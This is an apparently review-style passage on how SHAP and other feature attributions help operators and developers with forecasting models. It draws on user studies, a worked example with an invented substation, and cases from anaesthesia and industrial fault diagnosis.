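User studies have found a similar pattern for charts of Shapley values. Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, collected 3,735 case reviews from 37 participants, five of whom were professional fraud analysts. The cases came from five datasets, including card fraud, credit and maternal health, and none involved forecasting a time series. Participants saw a risk score, a chart of the four features with the largest Shapley values, and short statements such as "Age value of 70 is high". They decided whether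 the case was a risk, said how confident they were, and rated the explanation as clear or confusing. As a control, they saw some cases with the score but no explanation.

The study compared eight versions of Shapley values that differ in how they fill in absent features. The odds ratios for four of them are shown below. A ratio of 1 means no effect, and 1.5 means the odds of a correct decision, or of a higher rating, are 1.5 times as high. Accuracy and confidence are relative to no explanation, and clarity is relative to the average explanation.

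| Absent features are | Accuracy | Confidence | Clarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set to zero | 1.04 | 1.20 | 0.57 |
| Set to their averages | 1.05 | 1.49 | 1.17 |
| Drawn separately from past data | 1.19 | 1.20 | 1.52 |
| Inferred from the known features | 0.99 | 1.58 | 1.23 |

None of the eight versions reliably improved accuracy. The results are uncertain enough that a moderate gain is possible, but the best estimates fall both above and below 1. Confidence rose most with the version that infers absent features from known ones, the kind Chen and colleagues call true to the data, but its estimated effect on accuracy was almost exactly zero.

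The audit also found that the technical checks used to compare attribution methods did not predict what people would find helpful. Setting absent features to zero gave the best result in a deletion test but the least clear explanations. Explanations that concentrated on a few features, which designers often assume are easier to use, were associated with lower confidence. A developer who chooses an attribution method by its deletion score therefore doesn't know how operators will respond to it.

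Participants' accuracy depended most on the model's error. The further the model's score was from the truth, the more likely people were to decide wrongly, and none of the explanations reliably prevented this. Professional analysts were no more accurate than the other participants, but there were only five of them, too few to be conclusive.

In an experiment on house prices, a SHAP display helped people more when it also highlighted the features that gave the model information people lacked. In *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-Making* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2025), 421 people in the United States each estimated the prices of 12 houses, then revised their estimates after seeing a model's prediction. The predictions reduced their average error by 5.96 percentage points without an explanation, 5.88 points with SHAP values, and 6.94 points with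 SHAP values and highlighting, so SHAP alone made no difference.

To choose the highlights, the researchers collected price estimates from other people working alone. They calculated how much an ideal decision-maker who knew only those estimates would gain from the model's prediction, and used the Shapley formula to divide this gain among the features, whereas ordinary SHAP divides the prediction itself. So a feature that people already take into account can have a large SHAP value but no highlight.

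Guo and colleagues made this possible by disguising two of the six features, including the quality of the house's materials, so that the model could use them but participants couldn't interpret them. With a second model that was about as accurate but lacked those two features, the highlighted display reduced the error by only 5.31 points. In a control room, this approach would mean emphasising what the controller probably doesn't know, such as a change in expected solar output, and giving less space to the obvious effect of a frost. None of the participants were experts, and the gain of about one point is modest.

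### When people can check the explanation

Defenders of explanations argue that these studies test the wrong situation, and that an explanation should help people who can compare it with what they know or can see. The best evidence for this is *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues, 2024). In its two randomised experiments, experts inspected images with the help of an AI score, and half of them also saw a heatmap of the regions that had influenced the score.

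In the first experiment, 48 workers at a Siemens factory in Switzerland checked 200 images of circuit boards for defects. In the second, 113 American radiologists looked for lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays. Balanced accuracy is the average of the success rates on healthy and on faulty cases:

| | Workers, score only | Workers, with heatmap | Radiologists, score only | Radiologists, with heatmap |
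|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 88.6% | 96.3% | 79.1% | 83.8% |
| Followed correct predictions | 93.5% | 98.6% | 72.4% | 82.1% |
| Overruled wrong predictions | 86.4% | 96.9% | 57.7% | 50.8% |

With heatmaps, the workers relied on the AI more appropriately, following it more often when it was right and overruling it more often when it was wrong, without taking longer. Nearly three-quarters of them did better than the AI alone.

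The radiologists also became more accurate, but only because they accepted more of the AI's correct predictions. With the heatmap, they overruled fewer of its mistakes, which is a concern for a hospital that wants clinicians to catch a faulty model. Still, the heatmap did not lead them to miss more disease. Radiologists in both groups found 90.4 per cent of the X-rays with lesions, compared with 71.4 per cent for the AI alone.

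The figures for overruling the AI rest on only about five mistakes in 200 circuit boards and five in 50 X-rays, judging by its accuracy. A different handful of errors could have changed the result for either group. Senoner and colleagues also mention an earlier experiment in which some of the AI's output was systematically biased and explanations improved accuracy by only 1.5 percentage points. They suggest that the bias may have lowered participants' trust in the AI.

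The difference between the two groups may come from how easily they could check the heatmap. The workers had a picture of a faultless board for comparison, so when the heatmap marked a spot, they could see whether a component was missing. A radiologist still has to decide whether a marked shadow is a lesion, which was already the difficult part. The study did not test this explanation, and the tasks differed in other ways.

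A forecast attribution falls between these cases because an operator can check only some of it. At the substation with backup heaters, the forecast of 78 MW comes with +13 MW for yesterday's load and +10 MW for the cold. A controller who remembers a quiet evening could notice that yesterday's reading of 80 MW is wrong and look at a second meter. The controller can also check that cold should raise demand. But nobody in the control room can check that the cold adds 10 MW rather than 14.

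Some faults don't show up in the attributions. If a forecasting model has no data on school holidays, its forecast for the first day of the holidays will be wrong, but its attributions for load and temperature will look sensible. To catch the error, the controller has to think of a factor that isn't listed. Attributions should therefore help most when a reading is wrong or an input moves the forecast in an implausible direction, and least when the model lacks a relevant input. None of these experiments compared the two kinds of fault in a forecasting task.

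### From volunteers to control rooms and wards

Most participants in the forecasting and house-price studies were lay people, and one study used only language models. Some of their results may apply to operators, and others may not.

Explanations probably look less useful in studies whose participants lack domain knowledge than they would be to an operator. Saluja and colleagues' participants had no experience of the company's sales, and the values they saw had no recognisable units. By contrast, a ward manager who reads that an expected rise in absences is based on last week's sickness figures can compare this with what is happening on the ward. But the advantage of expertise can be small. When Senoner and colleagues repeated the circuit-board task with online workers, heatmaps improved their balanced accuracy by 6.3 points, compared with 7.7 for the factory staff.

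The rise in confidence is more likely to carry over. It appeared in the audit by Oliveira e Silva and colleagues, where about half the participants rated their knowledge of machine learning as high and two-thirds had used Shapley explanations before. So familiarity with the method did not seem to prevent it.

Operators also work with a system for months and see how its forecasts turn out. A grid controller, unlike the participants in the skin-lesion study, knows the next day whether the forecast was right. This feedback could improve their calibration, but it could also lead to complacency if errors are rare. AT&T's engineers relaxed their checks as good results accumulated, which is reasonable until a situation arises that the system handles badly. A one-hour experiment can't show either process, and both the Siemens and the X-ray images contained more faults than experts would normally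 see.

In the study closest to everyday work, by Rollwagen and colleagues, 16 hospital staff tried a tool for planning nurses' shifts. The tool's suggested changes to the shift plan, not its forecasts, were explained with short phrases such as "reduction of overstaffing". Participants accepted an average of 4.50 of the six suggestions with reasons and 4.44 without. Their confidence was also almost the same, at 5.75 and 5.69 on a seven-point scale.

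Eye tracking did show that, with explanations, participants typically spent more of their time looking at the suggestions (23.7 per cent, up from 18.8) and less looking at the shift plan (63.5 per cent, down from 71.2). Rollwagen and colleagues suggest that the explanations made it less necessary to check the plan by hand. That saves effort if the suggestions are good, but planners who check the plan less may miss bad suggestions. The study did not record whether the accepted suggestions were good, so it can't show which effect was stronger.

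Rollwagen and colleagues also describe a scheduling system, used with 156 nurses, that shows SHAP explanations for its workload predictions. Nurses who engaged more with the explanations were more satisfied. These were working staff using the system in practice, but satisfied users may be more inclined to read explanations, and satisfaction doesn't show whether they relied on the right predictions.

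For now, an organisation that adds feature attributions to a forecast display should expect operators to like them and perhaps to feel surer of their decisions, but it should not assume that operators will catch more bad forecasts. None of these studies gave working operators feature attributions for a forecast and then scored their decisions against actual outcomes.

### Other ways to prompt a second look

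Some design changes target over-reliance more directly. Lukassen and colleagues recommend a separate warning when the inputs lie outside the range of the training data, shown before any written explanation. At the substation, the warning would flag a load of 20 MW on a freezing day even if the explanation made it sound normal. The warning has to be based on the combination of inputs, since 20 MW might be ordinary on a summer night.

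Another option is to ask operators for their own estimate before they see the forecast. Ventura and colleagues cite evidence that committing to an independent judgement first reduces over-reliance. This extra step takes time, so it suits day-ahead planning better than responding to an alarm.

Operators can also judge a forecaster by its record. One version of the hospital tool showed the previous month's forecasts next to what had happened. Participants' average confidence with this version was between their averages for the plain forecast and for the forecast with only uncertainty bands, but did not differ significantly from either. With it, they identified 75 per cent of the days on which the absence forecast was most uncertain, compared with 44 per cent without it. They always used this version last, though, so practice may explain part of the improvement.

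## How do attributions help developers find faults?

An error score gives a developer the date and size of each bad forecast, but not the inputs behind it. Attributions show which inputs influenced the forecast, which shortens the list of possible causes. They rarely identify the fault on their own, because different faults can produce similar attributions. The developer still has to change the data or the model and measure the error again.

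### From a bad forecast to a confirmed cause

A workable procedure has five steps:

1. Pick the worst misses, but from different weeks. One cold spell can fill the top of the list with ten examples of the same fault.
2. Attribute each miss, with the same baseline and the same blocks of input every time.
3. Attribute some ordinary days too, matched by weekday and season. In the foundation-model study by Hertel and colleagues, the previous day's load influenced Chronos-2 far more on Tuesdays than on Mondays or weekends, so a normal Tuesday looks odd beside a normal Sunday.
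4. Form a hypothesis about the cause.
5. Change the data or the model to test it, then measure the error on the bad days and on the whole test period.

Suppose the invented substation, with its linear formula 20 + 0.5*L* + *C*, forecasts 60 MW for a frosty evening and the actual load is 72 MW. Compared with the usual day, yesterday's load adds 10 MW to the forecast and the cold term subtracts 5 MW, although it added about 7 MW on other frosty evenings. The temperature reading that produced the −5 MW is exactly 15 °C, so the developer suspects that the thermometer is stuck. A nearby weather station reports 3 °C, and with that value the formula forecasts 72 MW.

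Other faults leave other traces, some of them faint:

| Suspected fault | Likely attributions | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Leaked input | One input dominates, even in forecasts that seem too good | Rebuild the input from values available at the cutoff, retrain, and see whether the test error rises |
| Ignored covariate | Near zero on days when it should matter | Change its value and rerun; the forecast barely moves |
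| Spurious cue | A large share for something irrelevant | Measure the error on data without the cue |
| Bad sensor | An unusual sign or size on a few days | Substitute another sensor's reading and rerun |
| Changed data | Often normal, while the error grows | Retrain on recent data and test on later data |
| Missing input | Normal, with misses on dates that have something in common | Add the input and test on other dates |

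Developers who start from the worst forecasts can overlook leaks and spurious cues, because these faults make test errors look good. *Towards Benchmarking the Utility of Explanations for Model Debugging* (2021) calls models that rely on them "right for the wrong reasons" and argues that the choice of cases to inspect is crucial to finding the bug. It is therefore also worth computing attributions for some of the best forecasts and a few random ones. Software makes this fairly easy. The toolkit described in *KnowIt* (Theunissen, Rabe and colleagues, 2026) can explain random points or those where the model does best. According to *Unified Zero-Shot Time Series Forecasting* (2026), the Darts forecasting library includes a SHAP explainer for foundation models, although it uses the slow permutation method by default.

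### The first working day after Christmas

Chronos-2's forecast for 7 January 2025 was too low. That was the first working day after the Christmas period, and the day before was a public holiday in Baden-Württemberg. The SHAP values show that the holiday input raised the forecast, as it should when people return to work, while the previous day's low load pulled it down. The forecast for 8 January was more accurate because the model could use the load from the 7th.

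Hertel and colleagues suggested adding inputs for long weekends and school holidays but did not test this. The test would take little work, since Chronos-2 accepts new covariates without training.

A comparison with 2 May makes the diagnosis less certain. The previous day's load lowered that forecast too, and the researchers present 2 May as a day when the holiday input helped. This effect is therefore normal after a holiday and can't be the whole explanation. The longer break before 7 January may matter, because more of the recent load was low. A developer could test this by replacing the load of 6 January with that of an ordinary working day and rerunning the model. If the forecast stayed too low, the older load would be part of the cause.

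The evidence for a long-weekend input is also mixed. Two of the other bad days, 4 October 2024 and 20 June 2025, were Fridays after a Thursday holiday, which fits the idea. But 2 May was also such a Friday, and the researchers don't name it as a bad day. An input that only marked long weekends would have the same value on all three days.

### Christmas itself, and what "December" means

The Temporal Fusion Transformer made errors before Christmas because its attention cannot look ahead to later holidays. Its calendar inputs did not include the date, so those holidays were the main sign, apart from recent load, that Christmas was near.

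An attribution for the 20 December forecast would give those later holidays exactly zero. To confirm the cause, a developer could remove the holiday mark from the 25th and check that the forecast for the 20th doesn't change. More training data would not fix the fault, but the developer could let the attention cover the whole horizon, which is legitimate because the calendar is known in advance, or add an input that counts the days until Christmas.

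SHAPformer's inputs included the later holidays, but its explanations were unexpected in a different way. The month input raises the forecast in winter, except in December, when it lowers it. On December weekdays that are not holidays, the holiday input raises the forecast. The model apparently uses low load as its baseline for December and adjusts upward for ordinary working days.

Hertel and colleagues consider this unexpected but plausible given the long holiday season, and it doesn't prove a fault. But the training data ran from 2015 to 2018, so the model learned the rule from four Decembers. If factories worked through the holidays one year, the forecast could be too low. A developer has no data to test that case, but can check whether errors are larger in early December than in late November and warn operators about the assumption.

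### Equal errors, different cues

SHAPformer appears to rely mainly on past load, while the equally accurate standard Transformer appears to rely more on the calendar. If this difference is real, the two models would fail on different days. After a sudden, lasting drop in demand, a forecaster that follows recent load should adjust within days, while one that follows the calendar would keep forecasting the old level for longer. If the load meter failed, the calendar-based forecaster would be safer.

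Chronos-2 and TabPFN-TS can be compared more directly because the same method explained both. TabPFN-TS relied much more on the holiday input for its Sunday forecasts. A developer choosing between them could remove the holiday markers from a few test weeks and rerun both models. If the calendar feed is unreliable, the result of this test may matter more than the 7 MW gap in average error.

### Sudden drops in mobile traffic

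Fernández Pérez, Fiandrino and their co-authors built AIChronoLens because ordinary attributions did not help them find errors in mobile-traffic forecasts. When they grouped the SHAP scores of many forecasts by shape, each group contained very different input windows. They could not tell from the scores alone when the model did well and when it failed.

Their tool adds information about the shape of the window. It builds a table comparing every reading with every other. An entry is near 1 if both readings are peaks or both are troughs, and near −1 if one is a peak and the other a trough. The tool then calculates how strongly each row correlates with the attributions. Plotted over time, these correlations form triangles. Fernández Pérez and colleagues found that sharp triangles went with accurate forecasts. Blurred triangles went with large errors, mostly when traffic fell abruptly and the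 model wrongly predicted where the fall would stop.

They then looked at the training data and found few examples at the traffic volumes where the model went wrong. After they added data with abrupt drops and retrained, the mean absolute error around the drops fell from 0.921 to 0.619. Over the whole test set it rose slightly, from 0.67 to 0.69, so an operator would have to decide if better forecasts of abrupt drops justify slightly worse forecasts elsewhere.

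The case follows the procedure through to a repair, but it is limited evidence that attributions help find faults. Simple plots of the error against the load, and against changes in the load, located the problem without them. The retrained network also had an extra function before its output, so the new data may not account for all of the improvement.

In a second dataset, the number of users connected to a base station in Madrid, the forecast errors jumped from too high to too low. Many of these jumps coincided with large changes between consecutive columns of the plot. Where these changes occurred, the error changed sign in 65 per cent of cases and averaged 0.46, compared with 0.13 overall. The researchers attribute these errors to data that are inherently hard to predict. Because their tool handles only one variable, they could not check whether another input would have explained the jumps.

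They also trained a second network to predict the forecaster's error from the plots and correct the forecast in advance. This lowered the squared error in three of four combinations of model and dataset, at best from 0.226 to 0.098, but raised it from 0.284 to 0.321 for PatchTST on the user counts. Such a correction can improve forecasts without helping developers learn what is wrong with the model.

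### Planted faults

In real cases nobody knows for certain what the fault was, so researchers also plant faults and check whether explanations reveal them. The best-known tests used images. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) trained a network to distinguish birds from dogs after placing every bird on a sky background and every dog in a bamboo forest. The network classified backgrounds with no animal in them with 97 per cent accuracy, so it had learned to rely on the background. The attribution methods highlighted the background.

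Attributions were less useful for other faults. When the researchers mislabelled 10 per cent of the training images, the attributions for those images looked much the same as those from a network trained on the right labels. Some methods also gave nearly unchanged attributions after the researchers reset a network's upper layers to random values, though plain gradients and integrated gradients did not.

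In the same study, 54 people acted as quality testers for a company selling a dog-breed classifier and rated, from 1 to 5, whether they would recommend it. With integrated gradients, the median rating was 3 both for a sound model and for one that relied on the background. With plain gradients, it was 4 for the sound model and 2 for the faulty one, but some participants still recommended the faulty model. Participants rejected models with other faults more firmly, mainly because the predicted breeds were visibly wrong. They knew what dogs look like, and the researchers could not say whether people would rely as much on predictions in an unfamiliar task.

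A planted fault is also easier to find, because the person checking knows where to look. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), a follow-up co-written by Adebayo, reports that explanations often help detect spurious signals that someone already suspects but are poor at revealing unexpected ones. This is a good reason to write down suspected faults before looking at attributions, and to ask operators what could plausibly go wrong.

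### Shortcuts in time series

The closest test on forecasters comes from Kraus, Steinmann and colleagues (2024), in *Right on Time*. They added artificial patterns to the training series that helped predict the target, then left those patterns out of the test series. One kind of shortcut sat at particular time steps, and another was a regularly repeating impulse. For shortcuts at particular time steps, these are the squared errors on the clean test data of an energy dataset:

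| Forecaster | Trained without shortcut | Trained with shortcut | After correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| NBEATS | 0.26 | 0.94 | 0.58 |
| PatchTST | 0.23 | 0.96 | 0.45 |
| TiDE | 0.26 | 1.19 | 0.52 |

The shortcut multiplied the test error by about four, while the error on the training data changed by at most 0.03. A developer whose test data contained the same shortcut would have seen nothing wrong.

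For the correction, a person marks the input cells that the forecaster should not use. Training then minimises

total loss = forecast error + λ · average of ( attribution × mark )²

where the mark is 1 for a forbidden cell and 0 elsewhere, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The attributions come from a version of integrated gradients, averaged over all forecast steps. Because the penalty acts on the attributions directly, a cleaner explanation afterwards would prove little. The lower error on clean data is the real evidence that the forecaster relies less on the shortcut, and the table shows that the repair was only partial.

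Kraus and colleagues generated the marks from the known positions of the shortcuts, so their forecasting test measures whether feedback repairs a forecaster, not whether a person could have spotted the shortcut in the attributions. Marking only 5 per cent of the samples was enough for a clear improvement, and errors in up to 10 per cent of the marks did little harm.

The same paper describes a real fault in a classifier that detects defective runs of a metal press. The press ran at different speeds, which changed the forces on the sensor but not the quality of the parts. When speed was confounded with defects in the training data, the network reached 66 per cent accuracy on clean test data, compared with 95 per cent when training runs had matching speeds. Its attributions concentrated on two regions of the sensor curve that an engineer knew to be irrelevant. Penalising the network's reliance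 on those regions raised accuracy to 78 per cent, but new attributions showed it using other irrelevant regions. Penalising four regions raised accuracy to 82 per cent.

A repaired model can also start relying on another shortcut. In a sleep-stage classifier with two planted shortcuts, correcting for only one left test accuracy at 24 per cent or less. Correcting for both raised it to 48 per cent, compared with 62 per cent without any shortcut. The fifth step of the procedure therefore has to include computing attributions again.

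### Watching attributions after deployment

A fault can also appear months after a model enters service, and the total error may not reveal it. The developers of SHAP showed this in 2020 with a tree-based model that predicted how long hospital procedures would take. They trained it on one year of data, simulated its use over the next three years, and divided its error among the inputs.

Partway through the data, the researchers deliberately swapped the labels of operating rooms 6 and 13. The swap was not visible in the overall error, but the part of the error due to the "room 6" input changed abruptly. The same charts showed two problems they had not planted. A spike in the error due to the general anaesthesia input came from a temporary fault in the electronic records. The input for atrial fibrillation, a heart-rhythm disorder, at first reduced the error and later increased it, because new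 technology and staffing had changed how long its treatment took.

TempShap divides a forecaster's error in a similar way. Zhao and colleagues adapted it from SAGE, which gives each input one value for a whole dataset, but TempShap keeps separate values for each forecast and each step ahead. Monitoring needs these separate values because a fault that lasts three days would disappear in a yearly average.

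Error attributions can still mislead. Suppose new heat pumps double the effect of cold at the substation. On a day with *L* = 80 and *C* = 12, the load is now 84 MW, but the linear formula still forecasts 72. The cold's contribution to reducing the squared error rises from 119 to 287, so it looks more useful than before, although the forecast is now 12 MW too low. The calculation divides only the improvement over the baseline forecast among the features and leaves the remaining squared error of 144 unassigned, so a developer should also plot that remainder.

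If outcomes arrive late, a developer can monitor the forecasts' attributions in the meantime. *Explanation Shift* (2022) proposed this for tabular data, using changes in SHAP values to detect changes in the data. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) found that the approach detected changes in the inputs better than the best competing methods in its experiments. Unlike the raw inputs, attributions reflect what the model uses. If the substation's forecaster were *L* − 5, which ignores the weather, a faulty temperature feed would trigger an alarm on the raw inputs but leave every attribution unchanged.

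Attributions can change without forecasts getting worse. *Explanatory Model Monitoring to Understand the Effects of Feature Shifts on Performance* (2024) tests the link between attributions and performance by changing only some of the inputs, measuring how much the model's performance changes, and correlating that with the importance assigned to those inputs. The same test would suit forecasting models.

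Developers have less experience monitoring attributions over time in forecasting. *Drift detection on feature attributions for monitoring visual reinforcement learning models* (2026) reports success in simulated port surveillance, but its system needs stronger hardware and doesn't forecast a series. Monitoring is harder in forecasting because attributions change with the season and around holidays even when nothing is wrong. A monitor should compare this December with earlier Decembers, and it needs a new reference after each retraining.

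### Faults that leave no trace

The heat-pump example also shows a limit of monitoring the forecast's attributions. They are +10 MW for the load and +7 MW for the cold both before and after the heat pumps arrive, because neither the inputs nor the formula has changed. Developers can detect the problem only by checking the actual load.

Attributions also don't reveal a constant error. If training had set the formula's constant to 30 instead of 20, every forecast would be 10 MW too high, but the attributions would stay the same because the baseline forecast would also be 10 MW too high. Similarly, if the meter that recorded the training loads read low, the forecaster would learn to forecast low, and its attributions would not point to the meter.

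Attributions also cannot identify an input the forecaster lacks. To find a missing variable, the developer has to compare the errors with information from outside the model, such as school terms, factory closures or an operator's memory of the day. In the foundation-model study, the strongest clue to the missing calendar inputs was the list of dates with poor forecasts, not the SHAP values.

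## How do attributions help people act after a warning?

A forecast becomes a warning when it crosses a limit. Suppose the transformer at the invented substation can carry 75 MW, and the forecaster with the backup-heater rule predicts 78 MW for 18:00 tomorrow. The control room has about a day to work out whether the overload is real, what is causing it and what to do. Relative to the usual 55 MW, the explanation attributes +13 MW to yesterday's load and +10 MW to the cold. These attributions are a good guide to what the controller should check first, but a poorer guide to the remedy, because they describe how the forecaster reached 78 MW rather than how the load would respond to an action.

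### From the alarm to the next forecast

The controller starts with the inputs that have the largest attributions, since an error in either could have caused the alarm. A second meter can confirm yesterday's load, *L*, and another weather service can confirm the temperature behind the cold, *C*. If a value turns out to be wrong, the controller corrects it and reruns the forecaster:

| What the check finds | Forecast |
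|---|---|
| Both inputs are right | 78 MW |
| The temperature feed is faulty and *C* is really its usual 5 | 65 MW |
| The load meter is faulty and *L* was really its usual 60 | 62 MW |
| Tomorrow will be two degrees milder, so *C* is 10 | 70 MW |

In the second case someone has to repair the feed, but nobody needs to relieve the transformer.

In the last row, a forecast two degrees milder takes 8 MW off the load and clears the alarm, because the heater rule applies only when *C* is above 10. This would surprise a controller who had seen only the attributions, since 10 MW for seven degrees of cold makes a two-degree change look unimportant. The effect shows up only on rerunning the model with slightly different temperatures.

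These checks can't catch a fault that prevents a warning. If the feed had stuck at 10 °C before the frost arrived, *C* would have stayed at 5, the forecast would have been 65 MW, and nobody would have looked at its explanation. The control room therefore also needs automatic checks on the inputs of every forecast, including those that trigger no warning.

If both inputs are right, the likely cause is a cold spell that began before yesterday and will last through tomorrow. The controller can change neither the cold nor yesterday's load, so the attribution explains the alarm but doesn't show what to do about it. The controller's options, such as connecting some customers to a neighbouring substation, asking a factory to postpone its evening shift or discharging a battery, come from the control room's procedures and are not inputs to this forecaster.

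The forecast does help the controller decide how much load to move. Moving 3 MW of customers would lower the expected load from 78 MW to the 75 MW limit, but if the forecast is too low as often as it is too high, the actual load would still exceed the limit about half the time. So the controller moves 5 MW, and the load at 18:00 is 73 MW instead of 78 MW.

That reading causes a problem two days later, when it enters the formula as "yesterday's load". If *C* is still 12, the forecast is 20 + 36.5 + 12 + 6 = 74.5 MW and the alarm clears. But the customers' demand hasn't fallen. Without the transfer, the reading would have been 78 MW and the forecast 77 MW. The forecast should therefore be 77 MW if the controller returns the customers to the substation, and 72 MW if they stay with the neighbour. The formula is wrong in both cases because it treats the transfer as a drop in demand. Adding the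 5 MW back to the reading before using it corrects the error.

An earlier forecast run can also be a more useful baseline once an alarm is active. Suppose this morning's run used a milder weather forecast, with *C* at 8, and predicted 68 MW, while the afternoon run predicts 78 MW. The standard explanation still lists yesterday's load first, at +13 MW, although that input is the same in both runs. With the morning run as the baseline, the explanation attributes the whole 10 MW rise to the weather, 4 MW directly and 6 MW through the heaters. *Attributing Differences Between Forecast Runs to Input Changes* (2026) applies this kind of comparison to bank forecasts, such as those for the US Federal Reserve's stress tests. It also suits a control room, where operators usually want to know what has changed since everything last looked normal.

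Other fields split the work after an alarm among several tools. For failures of Linux computers, *Understanding Online Failure Prediction in Linux Through Complementary Multi-View Explainability* (2026) proposes four components. The first estimates how much warning time is attainable. The second looks for influential inputs that are likely upstream drivers, using Granger analysis, which tests whether the past of one series improves forecasts of another. The third compares the case with known types of failure, and the fourth uses counterfactuals to indicate whether any plausible corrective change exists. The researchers tested the components on faults they injected, which they note may not capture the variety of real failures.

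### Five anaesthetists and a risk score

The best-known experiment on explained warnings concerns hypoxaemia, or low blood oxygen, which can harm patients under general anaesthesia. Monitors show the fall in oxygen only once it has started. Lundberg, Nair and colleagues (2017) built Prescience, a system that forecasts hypoxaemia, and described it in *Explainable machine learning predictions to help anesthesiologists prevent hypoxemia during surgery*. They trained a gradient-boosted model on surgical records from two hospitals, taken from a collection of 53,126 procedures. During an operation, the model estimates the odds that blood oxygen saturation will be 92 per cent or lower at some point in the next five minutes.

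The display shows how these odds compare with normal and which factors raised or lowered them. In the example shown, the odds are 2.4 times normal. A high body mass index multiplies them by 1.9, a low tidal volume (the amount of gas per breath) by 1.4, a normal pulse by 0.75 and everything else by 1.2. These factors multiply to about 2.4 because the system computes Shapley values for the logarithm of the odds, and adding logarithms is the same as multiplying the numbers. An anaesthetist can't change a patient's weight during an operation but can change how the patient is ventilated, so this explanation, unlike the substation's, includes something to act on.

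To test the system, the researchers replayed recorded operations to five practising anaesthetists, who rated the risk of hypoxaemia relative to normal. There were 198 ratings of risk over the whole procedure, made at the start of an operation, and 523 ratings of risk over the next five minutes, made during one. Each anaesthetist had Prescience's help for half of the cases and only the patient data for the other half. The table shows the area under the curve, the chance that a rater gives a higher risk to a case that led to hypoxaemia than to one that didn't. Random guessing would score 0.5.

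| | Whole operation | Next five minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Anaesthetists alone | 0.60 | 0.66 |
| Anaesthetists with risk score and explanation | 0.76 | 0.78 |
| Prescience alone | 0.83 | 0.81 |

The improvement is large, but no group saw the risk score without the explanation. Copying the score and ignoring the explanation would have given the anaesthetists 0.81 in the second task, more than they achieved with both, so the score alone could account for the whole gain. The explanations may have helped by persuading the anaesthetists to use the score, but the experiment can't show whether they did.

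There is some evidence against the more ambitious hope that explanations let experts catch the model's mistakes. Even with the explanation, the anaesthetists did slightly worse than the model, Prescience. Lundberg and colleagues infer that when the anaesthetists moved their estimates away from Prescience's, they were more likely to be wrong than right.

The anaesthetists also treated no patients in the study, so it measured how well they anticipated hypoxaemia, not how they acted on a warning. When the paper appeared in *Nature Biomedical Engineering*, the University of Washington (2018) promoted the system with the claim that knowing the reasons "enables the doctor to make better treatment decisions", but the experiment didn't record any treatment decisions. The study's widely repeated estimate, that anaesthetists could anticipate 30 per cent of events instead of 15, or 2.4 million more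 a year in the United States, assumes that they now anticipate 15 per cent. The test moments were also easier than real life in one respect, because the researchers left out ambiguous drops in oxygen, and about a third of the moments they chose led to hypoxaemia.

The suggestion that many of these events are preventable is based on attributing about 20 per cent of the model's risk prediction to drugs and settings that the anaesthetist controls. That figure is a share of the prediction, not of the events, and it doesn't show that changing those drugs or settings would have prevented any of them.

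### Warnings at the bedside since then

A warning can change what happens to patients. The review *Artificial intelligence and its clinical application in Anesthesiology* describes a randomised trial by Wijnberge and colleagues of a system that warns of low blood pressure during surgery, using 23 measurements of the arterial pressure wave. Patients whose anaesthetists had the system spent a median of 8.0 minutes with low blood pressure, against 32.7 minutes under standard care. This is much stronger evidence than the hypoxaemia study provides, because the trial measured an outcome in real operations. But it compared the warning system with standard care, so it can't show what feature attributions would add.

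Explained systems have not had the same test, or at least have not reached routine use. *Explainable artificial intelligence in anesthesiology prediction models* (Wang, Song and Wang, August 2026) reviews work published since 2018. The reviewers found that machine-learning models consistently predict better than conventional clinical scores but are largely unused at the bedside. SHAP is the dominant method for explaining these models, and the reviewers credit it with identifying targets that an anaesthetist can modify during an operation. They also found no standard framework for evaluating the explanations. Researchers continue to publish new hypoxaemia models, but *Hypoxemia prediction in pediatric patients under general anesthesia using machine learning* (Baek, Park and colleagues, 2026) is also retrospective, although Lundberg and colleagues asked for trials during live operations in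 2017.

### Finding the sensor behind an industrial alarm

In a factory, an alarm often comes from an anomaly detector, a model that scores how unusual the current readings are. From the score alone, an engineer can't tell which of hundreds of sensors to check first. *Conditional Attribution for Root Cause Analysis in Time-Series Anomaly Detection* (2026) reports that Paul Wurth, a blast-furnace company, finds an alarm useful only if it identifies the sensors behind the deviation. The furnace's cycles last several hours, and if staff discover a fault late, they can't recover the wasted material and energy.

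That paper's method looks for sensors that deviate from their normal pattern in the current context, rather than from their overall average. At the substation, an attribution that accounts for the weather would flag 80 MW on a mild evening but not in a hard frost, when that level would be ordinary. The researchers compared the method's results with process logs and with past anomalies that experts had annotated. They also planted faults in individual sensors and in correlated groups, and checked whether the method pointed to them.

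Planted faults of this kind test whether a method can find an altered reading. Finding the physical cause is harder, because a failed pump changes the readings of everything downstream, and the sensor whose reading changes most may be far from the pump. A common first step is to rank components by how far they deviate from normal. *Where Root Cause Analysis Fails* (2026) reports that the true cause was among the top 15 in 98 to 100 per cent of cases in benchmarks built from cloud software, but in only 35 to 64 per cent of cases in industrial benchmarks.

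An operator who works down such a list of 15 would therefore miss the true cause in at least a third of industrial incidents, even if a later stage reorders the list. The paper found no single additional signal that fixed this across the datasets. When the cause was on the list, a second stage that reranked the candidates did at least as well as the other ranking methods. Given a short document describing the plant, it beat the best of them by 7 to 18 percentage points on every benchmark. So the sensor data lacks some of what an engineer needs for a diagnosis, such as which pipe feeds which tank, and no attribution computed from that data alone can supply it.

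A failing sensor is easier to identify than a failing process. Lambert (2025), of the German Aerospace Center, presented work on isolating faulty sensors in a high-temperature heat pump in Cottbus. It applies WindowSHAP to an anomaly detector and also uses counterfactuals, which replace readings with normal sequences from the data or with the detector's reconstruction of what the readings should have been. Like the controller's check of the temperature feed, the counterfactual approach substitutes normal values to see whether the alarm clears. If it does, and an independent instrument disagrees with the suspect sensor, the engineer can replace the sensor instead of stopping the machine.

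These studies measure whether a method identifies the right sensor, but a ranking score can't show whether staff then act sooner or choose a better repair.

### When the treatment is one of the inputs

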